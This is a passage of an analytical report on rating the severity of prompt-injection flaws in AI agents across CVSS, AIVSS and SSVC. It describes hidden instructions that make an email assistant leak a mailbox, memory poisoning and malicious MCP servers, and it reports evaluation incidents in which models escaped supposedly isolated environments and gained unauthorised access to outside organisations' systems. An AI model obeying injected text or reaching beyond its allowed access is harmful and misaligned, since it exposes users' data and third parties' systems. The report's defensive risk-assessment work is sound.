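OX Security lists the response of ten products. Nine of the flaws had a severity of Critical and one, Upsonic's, was High.

| Status in OX's list | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Warning | Upsonic |
| Reported, with no patch listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay Framework, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |

The list gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, so it contains nine identifiers for ten products. Someone searching for that number could easily assume that the Bisheng patch also protects Jaaz. Only three of the ten products had been patched when OX published the list, which illustrates the risk of leaving protection to each builder, though some of the others may have released fixes since.

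A small project, llmist, added its own restriction. According to its *MCP Security*, llmist launches a server only if the command is one of eight approved programs or the builder has marked the server as trusted. It also rejects commands containing spaces or symbols that could chain commands together. But the approved programs include Python and Node, which can run code passed as arguments, so a builder still has to control the arguments.

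### Reporting one flaw to several suppliers

When a flaw is reported in one of the official MCP SDKs, whoever receives the report checks whether the other SDKs have the same problem, and the maintainers try to release their fixes and advisories together. This process doesn't cover the hundreds of separate products that use the SDKs.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would submit flaws on a standard form, which would make reports easier to reproduce and sort. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering more than conventional security bugs and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to the other organisations the flaw might affect.

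Someone who discovered a new way to hide instructions could then send one report, and the centre would forward it to the model's developer and the makers of B, C and D. This would help with attacks that transfer between models, since the first developer to receive a report may have no reason to warn its competitors. The centre would need to know which products use which model, and those records are often incomplete. Each additional recipient also makes the report more likely to leak before the flaw is fixed. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so the centre would have to base the publication date on something else, such as whether the makers of the most exposed products had restricted their agents.

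The proposal deals with who should hear about a flaw. The recipients could still disagree about who has to fix it.

### Duties in the European Union

EU law requires companies to share some information whether or not they agree on who owns the flaw. The AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software products.

| Who has the duty | Whom they must inform | About what | Applies from |
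|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | The model's capabilities and limitations, and how to integrate it | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | 2 August 2025, with the same extension for older models |
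| Manufacturer of a digital product | The national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; affected users | Vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturer of a digital product | The maker or maintainer of a component | Vulnerabilities that the manufacturer finds in that component | 11 December 2027 |

Under the AI Act, B's maker should receive documentation that explains the model's limitations, and the developer has to keep it up to date. A general warning about prompt injection might satisfy this duty. The Act doesn't clearly require the developer to alert B's maker each time someone discovers a new attack. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk.

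The Cyber Resilience Act has much tighter deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. These deadlines would apply if someone actually stole mail through B, but not if a researcher only demonstrated the attack. B's maker couldn't avoid reporting the theft by arguing that the model behaved as intended, because the vulnerability would be in B.

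The Act may not apply if B is only a web service, since it generally covers software that people install and the remote processing that supports it. It is also uncertain whether a model on another company's servers counts as a component of B. If it doesn't, B's maker may have no duty to tell the model's developer about the attack, even after December 2027. Weights that B's maker downloads and ships with the product fit the definition of a component more easily.

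### What would settle the question

The CVE Program could settle part of the disagreement by stating whether a foundation model is a product in its own right and whether following a stranger's instruction violates an implicit security policy. The AI Working Group's playbook would be an obvious place for this.

The rest depends on whether the model can be used securely. Researchers could test this by building useful versions of B, C and D with restricted permissions, then replacing the model with a script of the attacker's commands, as in the test for a "not affected" claim. If the products still did their jobs and the attacker caused no serious harm, each vulnerable product would be at fault for lacking those restrictions. If every useful version allowed serious harm, there would be a strong case for one CVE covering the model.

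Evidence about fixes would help to decide who should act, even when someone else owns the flaw. If the MCP maintainers adopted a stricter default, researchers could compare the number of installations it made safe with the number that separate patches had protected over a similar period. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classifies CVE records from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI. Adding who fixed each flaw and how long users waited would show whether suppliers, maintainers or deployers were usually able to protect people soonest.

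## Whether ratings agree and predict harm

Even if everyone agreed that the maker of the email assistant (B) should rate the hidden-instruction flaw, the rating would be of little use if another analyst would have rated it differently, or if highly rated flaws did no more damage than the rest. Raters who use environmental metrics, AIVSS factors or SSVC tables have to supply more information about the deployment. Supporters of these methods expect the extra information to improve ratings, but it could just make them more elaborate.

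Severity ratings need separate tests of whether different people give the same flaw the same rating, whether ratings differ when the cases differ, and whether highly rated flaws cause more harm. If everyone rated every flaw Critical, for example, they would agree perfectly, but the ratings would not distinguish serious flaws from minor ones.

### Agreement between raters

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 people who were using CVSS to assess vulnerabilities. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four of eight security problems. To choose the problems, the researchers asked experienced users which metrics caused arguments, then picked common types of vulnerability that would test those metrics.

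| Vulnerability | What the raters had to decide | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious image in a PDF opened in Google Chrome | Is the attack Network or Local? | 70% Network, 30% Local |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Is the attack Network or Local? | 40% Network, 60% Local |
| Website that runs an attacker's code when someone follows a prepared link | Does a user have to take part? | 76% yes |
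| Website that runs an attacker's code for anyone who visits the page | Does a user have to take part? | 58% yes |
| Five different vulnerabilities | Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component (Scope)? | 40% yes, 60% no, for each of them |

Raters agreed least about Scope. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than random ratings, agreement about Scope was below 0.1 for all five vulnerabilities. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope would get you "10 coin tosses". These disagreements can change a score considerably. FIRST's example rates the Acrobat flaw 7.8, but a rater who chose Network and a change of scope would have given it 9.6.

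Prompt injection raises all three disputes. B scores 8.7 if a malicious document counts as a Network attack and 6.9 if it counts as a Local one. An EchoLeak victim only had to ask Copilot a routine question, which is much like visiting an ordinary web page. EchoLeak's two scorers also disagreed about Scope. The changes to Scope and user interaction in version 4.0 may help, but the survey tested only the older version.

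Individual participants were also inconsistent. When 59 of them scored two of the same problems again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

The survey probably overstates disagreement about a typical vulnerability, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that were known to cause trouble. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas an assessment at work involves ten people on average. For AI agents, however, the survey may understate disagreement. It concentrated on metrics that depend little on context and left the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability for later research. Those losses account for most of the difference between deployments A to D. Participants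 commented 67 times that they lacked the context to rate these losses, compared with three to nine such complaints for each metric in the table.

The researchers also left environmental scores for future work, but asked who uses them. About 55% of participants used at least one of CVSS's optional scores at work, and 70% wanted to. Usage is higher than Assured's doubts about environmental metrics would suggest, but the figure includes scores that add only threat information. People who volunteer for a survey about CVSS may also be unusually keen on it.

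### Agreement about AI flaws

Two studies of prompt injection measured agreement on whether an attack had worked, which is easier to judge than severity. In *INFUSE* (2026), three annotators read what agents had done and decided whether each had complied with the injected instruction, knowingly refused it or been unaffected. Their agreement on compliance was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *ASPI* (2026) reports 0.78 on a similar judgement, but only 0.51 when raters judged how well the agent had done its job. Rating severity is more like that second judgement, because the rater has to decide how bad a result is as well as whether it happened.

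Replacing people with language models doesn't guarantee agreement either, since SkillVetBench's results depended heavily on which model was the judge.

One result for environmental metrics is encouraging. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) describes CVE-LLM, a system that fills in these metrics from a manufacturer's descriptions of its own equipment. When experts checked its output, the system scored 0.98 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. The experts may have been inclined to accept values the system had already suggested. Still, it seems plausible that raters would agree more if someone first wrote down the facts about a deployment.

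AIVSS adds ten factors on which raters can disagree. If two assessors differed by half a point on four of them, always in the same direction, their scores for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 would be about 1.5 apart. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes another way to rate AI risk, criticises CVSS for having no AI-specific modifiers. But such modifiers improve a rating only if raters can apply them consistently.

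### Telling different cases apart

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scoring systems distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks from the research literature, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and backdoors. Three language models rated every attack with CVSS 3.1, SSVC, DREAD and OWASP's Risk Rating, and the researchers reviewed and averaged the ratings.

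Many individual ratings hardly varied. The attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and SSVC's response was "immediate" for 47. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks because a security team couldn't use them to decide which is most dangerous.

Their own scores only partly support this. The researchers measured variation one metric at a time, mostly within a single type of attack, but the final CVSS scores varied more. The eight prompt injection attacks ranged from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). Three of the CVSS scores for jailbreaks don't match the metric values printed beside them. The paper gives 7.2, 7.2 and 5.4, but the formula gives 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7. The corrections lower the bottom of that group's range from 5.4 to 3.7, while the top stays at 8.2. Similar scores are a fault only if the attacks differ in how much harm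 they do, and the study had no independent measure of harm.

The rating process is another weakness. Averaging three ratings pulls extreme values towards the middle. The researchers also questioned models whose reasoning they doubted, and when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, they asked it for distinct ones. They checked the method on nine known vulnerabilities that people had already rated. The models matched every CVSS metric for seven of the nine, though they may have seen the published ratings in training. They matched every SSVC value for only one. Goldberg and Engelberg cite research in which models that made SSVC decisions from text tended to overstate the risk, so some of the 47 "immediate" responses may be due more to the models' overstatement than to the decision table.

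The study's biggest omission is the deployment. It rated each attack without saying what data, tools or permissions the product had, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan list missing context among the reasons the scores varied so little. After the owners of the chat window (A) and the coding agent (C) rescored a single flaw, it scored 0.0 in A and 9.4 in C, a wider range than all eight prompt injection attacks covered. The study is therefore better evidence against rating an attack in isolation than against CVSS with environmental metrics. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that future rating systems should consider a model's size, the sensitivity of its training data and how often attacks succeed, but these factors describe the model and the attack more than the product.

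### Adding the deployment

Later work has taken deployment into account. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences. They gave each threat a severity level and recorded which kinds of product it applies to, such as chatbots, agents and applications with a built-in model. This helps a company find the threats relevant to its product.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) rates threats to a payment protocol for agents separately for several arrangements of agents. It uses version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score with a score for agent capabilities. Different threats reached High in different arrangements, but this was almost certain because the assessor enters different capabilities for each arrangement and the formula turns them into different scores. Someone would have to attack the arrangements to find out whether these differences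 are right.

The largest test of adding context to severity ratings comes from ordinary cloud security. Goldberg and Engelberg, who work for the security company Sola, had an AI agent investigate 9,967 warnings that two commercial products had rated High in eight live cloud environments. The products give every warning from the same rule the same severity, wherever it occurs, whereas the agent examined each warning in its surroundings. In the paper's main example, a rule flags network settings that accept connections from any address. The agent finds that only internal equipment uses those settings and lowers the rating to Medium.

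The agent changed about three in four ratings, mostly downward. When the same rule produced several warnings in one environment, the agent often raised some of their ratings and lowered others. About half of the deciding evidence came from outside the item that had triggered the warning, which is a good reason not to rate a component by itself. The researchers checked the deciding facts against the live systems, and 99.4% of those they could settle were correct.

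Correct facts don't prove that the new severity was correct. Two analysts could agree that only internal equipment is exposed and still disagree about whether the problem is Medium or Low. Ratings also fell partly because every warning started at High and the agent needed less evidence to lower a rating than to raise it. The researchers didn't run the agent a second time, so it's unclear whether it would give the same ratings again.

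### Comparing scores with harm

Even for conventional software, scores are only loosely related to attacks. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four rating systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities disclosed over four months: CVSS, CISA's version of SSVC, the Exploitability Index and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. The systems agreed very little and ranked different vulnerabilities as the most urgent.

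Vulnerabilities that attackers later exploited tended to have higher CVSS scores, but so many vulnerabilities shared the same few severity bands that the bands gave little help in choosing between them. EPSS is designed to predict exploitation, yet fewer than 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities ever had an estimate above 50% before CISA added them to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The 50% threshold is a little harsh, since an estimate of 10% is a useful warning if most vulnerabilities are below 1%.

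Exploitation is also only a rough substitute for harm. A list of exploited vulnerabilities counts an attack that inconvenienced one office the same as one that closed a hospital. And the score may come too late to help. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) cites research in which roughly half of real-world exploits happened before anyone had published a CVSS score.

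OWASP used incidents involving AI products to help rank the broad risk categories in its 2026 list, but that ranking can't test a system that rates individual flaws in particular products. To use the incidents for such a test, researchers would have to identify the flaw and the deployment in each one, find or reconstruct the flaw's rating from before the incident, and estimate the loss. They would also need data on similar products that had no incidents, to tell whether high ratings were more common among the products that did.

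Laboratory studies cannot replace evidence of harm from deployed products. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) bases its framework on 12,180 experiments with AI models and a study of 151 people. This research shows how easily attackers can mislead a model or its users under controlled conditions, and how much certain defences help. To judge how severe a flaw is, a product's owner would also need to know what the misled model could do in that product.

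There appears to be no published test of AIVSS scores against later harm. The same is largely true of environmental scores. The earlier studies that Goldberg and Engelberg review simulated the benefits of adding context, examined how it would change the spread of scores, reported that assessors found the metrics hard to apply, or proposed filling them in automatically. None compared scores with actual losses. There are good reasons to think that a purchasing agent's spending limit affects how much a thief can take, but there is no evidence that any of these formulas gives the limit the right weight.

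### A study that could decide the matter

*AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, is a useful model because it separates three questions: whether another panel would give the same rating, whether the rating reflects real weaknesses, and whether the resulting decision is useful. It also predicts that agents with higher scores will fail less often when their tools or network connections develop faults, and sets 0.3 as the smallest correlation that would matter. The paper leaves the test for a later study.

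A similar study of severity ratings could use 20 flaws, some in models and some in frameworks, and describe each in four deployments like A to D. Each description would list the data, tools, permissions, approval steps and spending limits. Independent raters would score the 80 cases, each using only one method: a CVSS base score, CVSS with environmental metrics, AIVSS or the SSVC table for agents. Wunder and colleagues found that scoring ten vulnerabilities left people exhausted, so each rater should get about four cases. Rating every case three times would require 60 raters per method, or 240 in total, which isn't many more than took part in their survey. Some of the raters should score the same cases again months later.

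The base-score group would see the same descriptions but follow FIRST's worst-case rule, so its scores should hardly change between deployments. Those scores are therefore a fair baseline for judging whether the extra work is worthwhile. The researchers could also sort the deployments with Meta's Rule of Two, a second baseline that would take even less work.

To measure outcomes, the researchers could build working copies of the deployments with invented data and money, give professional attackers equal time on each, and record what they stole, altered or stopped. The researchers could also follow companies that run similar products for a year or two and record real losses. The copies would give quicker and cleaner results, but following companies would show which flaws criminals choose to attack. The raters would have to finish their ratings before anyone knew the outcomes.

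| Question | Measurement | Result that would favour adding context |
|---|---|---|
| Do raters agree? | Differences between ratings of the same case by the same method | Agreement at least close to that of base scores |
| Do ratings separate different cases? | How much of the variation comes from the deployment and how much from the rater | Most of it comes from the deployment |
| Do higher ratings go with more harm? | Whether the order of the ratings matches the order of the losses | A clearly better match than base scores achieve |
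| Does the rating improve decisions? | Losses prevented if a team fixes cases in the order given, with the same number of hours | Enough extra losses prevented to justify the time spent rating |

The last row matters most to a security team because a method could rank all 80 cases slightly better and still pick the same ten to fix first, which would make its extra questions a waste of time. AIVSS would also have to outperform CVSS with environmental metrics, since both use information about the deployment.

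Owners who see a high rating will often restrict the agent, which prevents the damage and makes the rating look like a false alarm in the data from companies. It would be wrong to avoid this by withholding serious warnings, since that would leave owners exposed for the sake of an experiment. The researchers could instead record the date of each restriction and count only the losses before it. Serious losses are presumably rare, so the researchers would need data from many companies, and most of the evidence would probably have to come from the copies.

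## Whether a deployment stays as it was rated

Real deployments change, whereas those in such a study would stay the same throughout. An owner who rates the email assistant (B) using environmental metrics, AIVSS factors or an SSVC table describes its tools, permissions and approval steps as they are that day, so the rating becomes unreliable when the description goes out of date.

Conventional systems have this problem too. FIRST lets an analyst lower the score of a server that runs only while it builds software, because attackers can't choose when to strike. If somebody leaves the server on all the time, that reduction is no longer justified. FIRST leaves each organisation to decide how often to update its metrics. The description of an agent can go out of date faster, since a user can often change what the agent does with a few clicks and without telling the security team.

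### Causes of change

A user can connect a new tool. OWASP gives the example of a free MCP server that provides a genuine service while secretly collecting data and inserting text into the agent's prompts. If an employee connected B to it, strangers would have another way to reach the model, and data from the mailbox could leak by another route. The supplier's AI BOM for B would still be accurate, because the supplier hasn't changed anything.

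An agent's memory changes more gradually. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker spends weeks sending harmless-looking messages to a marketing agent. The messages leave instructions in its long-term memory, such as an instruction to treat .io websites as authoritative. No single message would prompt the owner to rate the agent again.

A supplier can also replace the underlying model while keeping the same name. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that suggests how much this could matter. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave several models the same browser tools and tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the coding products around the models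 differed, so the model may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic reviewer about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the figures.

An agent can gain another agent's access without anyone editing its settings. OWASP notes that agents often temporarily take on the permissions of whoever or whatever triggers them. If an agent runs with the permissions of the person who starts a task, it can reach more when the finance director starts the task than when a trainee does, so a severity rating based on the trainee's account would be too low for the director's tasks.

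The remaining cause, the loss of human approval, has the best evidence.

### How approval changes with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

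Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. This may work well for code that a developer can test and undo, but it wouldn't help much with B, because a user can't recall an email by interrupting the agent after it has been sent.

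Some of the rise from 20% to 40% may come from users adjusting the default to suit themselves, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the rise doesn't mean that a fifth of users changed their minds. The data also come from one supplier and one product, used mostly for programming. Still, someone who rated the agent when the company first installed it would probably have assumed more human approval than it later received.

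The study describes autonomy as emerging from the model, the user and the product together, and "not a fixed property of a model or system". Anthropic concludes that pre-release tests can't fully show how an agent will behave in use.

The later article on auto mode gives further signs that approval was weakening. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

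An approval step can also become less effective while its settings stay the same. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In its study, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A rater who tested the approval step only with an alert employee early in a session would overestimate how well it works later.

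On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode's automatic checks the default for new sessions on several of its plans, unless the user or an administrator had fixed another setting. In an October update, it said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. A customer's record that "a person approves each command" could therefore become false without the customer changing anything.

This may have made some deployments safer, so an out-of-date rating could be too high as well as too low. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

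### Isolation that did not hold

In July 2026 two developers disclosed that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not. OpenAI (2026) had described its environment as "highly isolated", but models under test reached the internet and then another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left some environments with internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner had noticed, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest of these incidents was in April, so the description of the environments as isolated had been wrong for about three months.

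Suppose the owner of the coding agent (C) runs it on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it and no connection to anything else. The owner could reasonably rate every loss as None, which gives a CVSS score of 0.0. If the machine can in fact reach other organisations' systems and cause high losses there, the score is 6.4 for the same agent and flaw.

The two cases call for different precautions. A connection test before the first run could have found Anthropic's mistake, and the company says both partners should have validated every route to the internet. Such a test might not have helped OpenAI, whose environment had restrictions that later failed. The owner of a similar environment would also need to monitor it while the agent is running.

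These incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, on models without the usual release safeguards. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. The incidents show that specialists can be wrong about whether a system is isolated, but not how often isolation fails in ordinary products.

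### Deployment B in three configurations

Suppose a finance director starts with a version of B that can only read and summarise mail. A few months later she lets it send messages she has approved, and eventually she lets it work unattended. The table shows how severe the hidden-instruction flaw is at each stage, assuming somebody has published a demonstration and B has no other safeguards.

| Entry | Read-only | Sends after approval | Unattended |
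|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS: loss of confidentiality | None | High | High |
| CVSS: user interaction | None | Active | None |
| CVSS score | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| AIVSS: autonomy, tools, language | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| AIVSS: factor sum | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| AIVSS score | 7.8 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| SSVC: agent level | Copilot | Copilot | Specialist |
| SSVC: systemic impact | Contained | Significant | Significant |
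| SSVC response | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| VEX statement | Not affected, if no data can leave | Affected; check every draft | Affected; restrict recipients |

The AIVSS sums include 2.5 points for context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, which stay the same throughout.

When B gains the ability to send mail, its CVSS entry for confidentiality becomes false because an attacker can now extract the mailbox. The score stays at 6.9 because the new approval step offsets this loss, and the SSVC response doesn't change either. A security team that watched only the score and the SSVC response would miss the change, even though the VEX statement, which was true before, is now dangerously wrong.

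If the company itself wrote the "not affected" statement for its read-only installation, it should have withdrawn the statement when she changed the setting.

When B starts working unattended, the entries for user interaction, autonomy and agent level become false. "Affected" remains the correct VEX status, but the advice to check every draft is useless because nobody sees the drafts. If the company kept the read-only ratings, it would treat the flaw as Medium and leave it for regular maintenance, although the flaw would now be rated High under CVSS and require faster action under SSVC.

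The last column assumes that nothing checks B's messages. If the company replaced the finance director's approval with an automatic check, and counted the check as a filter, the CVSS score would still rise from 6.9 to 8.2. Anthropic's results suggest that the risk might fall instead, at least for coding. Prompt rescoring keeps the description of the deployment accurate, but the CVSS score still gives too much weight to human approval.

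### When to rate again

A rating can include the configuration it applies to. Radanliev and colleagues complain that suppliers usually produce inventories and VEX statements with no verifiable link to the running system. Their proposed system captures the environment, signs the resulting advisory and lets others replay the analysis to check it. B's owner could start with something simpler, such as a dated record of the model version, tools, permissions, memory settings, approval mode and linked agents. Software could then mark the rating as out of date if any of these changed.

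The owner also needs to decide which events require a new rating.

| Event | Where the owner could notice it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or wider permission | Configuration log | CVSS losses, AIVSS tools factor, SSVC inputs, VEX status |
| Approval switched off, or a new "don't ask again" rule | User and administrator settings | User interaction, autonomy, agent level, advice in the VEX statement |
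| New model or safeguard version | Log of which model answered | Results of injection tests, and any rating that relied on them |
| Memory switched on or shared | Settings and stored notes | Confidentiality, persistence |
| New link to another agent or account | Access logs | Losses in subsequent systems, identity and multi-agent factors, systemic impact |
| A limit fails a test | Scheduled tests and network monitoring | Every entry that relied on the limit |

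A deployment's settings may not be enough to show which rules are in effect. When a user turns on auto mode in Claude Code, it suspends standing rules that would allow almost any code to run, but leaves them in the settings file. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The record therefore has to show the active mode as well as the rules.

Some changes produce no event, such as notes gradually building up in memory or a user paying less attention to approval requests over time. Ratings that depend on these conditions need an expiry date.

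A company with 200 agents that each change twice a month would spend 100 hours a month on reviews if each review took 15 minutes. It could save some of that time by reviewing only changes that give an agent more freedom. If removing a tool leaves an agent's rating too high, the correction can wait for the next routine review.

### Limits outside the model

A company can also limit how much its deployments change. If the mail server lets B write only to approved recipients, that restriction holds even if the supplier replaces the model or the user stops reading drafts. A new tool could send data without using the mail server, so a network rule would have to block other routes. Claude Code administrators can fix the default approval mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

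These limits make agents less convenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability. OpenAI said its stricter controls after the July incident slowed research. Isolation is a limit outside the model, so the July disclosures are also a reason to keep testing such limits after installing them.

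With limits in place, the owner could rate B by the riskiest use its settings allow instead of by how the finance director uses it today. If she can turn off approval herself, the company would rate B as unattended from the start, at 8.7. If only an administrator can turn it off, the company could rate B at 6.9 until the administrator does. Some ratings would be higher than necessary, but the company would need to redo them only when a limit changed.

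### A rating that never changes

Supporters of a single worst-case rating set by the supplier argue that it stays valid when a deployment changes. If the supplier rates the hidden-instruction flaw 10.0, assuming that some agent has broad powers and no approval step, the score still applies when B gains a tool or loses its approval step. Nobody has to track the configuration, and an owner who forgets to rescore is at least not falsely reassured.

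The score is stable partly because it barely depends on how often attacks succeed. It could still need revision if builders found a use more harmful than any the supplier had considered reasonable.

The larger problem is false urgency. Suppose a company has 100 copies of B, of which 60 are read-only, 30 require approval and 10 work unattended. The supplier's score puts all 100 in the Critical queue. If the company used CVSS to score the actual configurations, the 10 unattended copies would be High and the rest Medium, so it would know to start with the unattended ones.

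The autonomy study suggests that most agent activity is well short of the worst case. In a sample of almost a million actions through Anthropic's public interface, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and warns that Claude often overestimated human involvement. The sample also counts actions, not deployments, so a busy coding agent affects the figures far more than an assistant that sends a few emails a day.

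A worst-case score is most useful as a fallback when a contextual rating has expired or nobody can confirm the configuration. The owner of a read-only assistant could keep the lower contextual rating as long as the record and the tests supported it.
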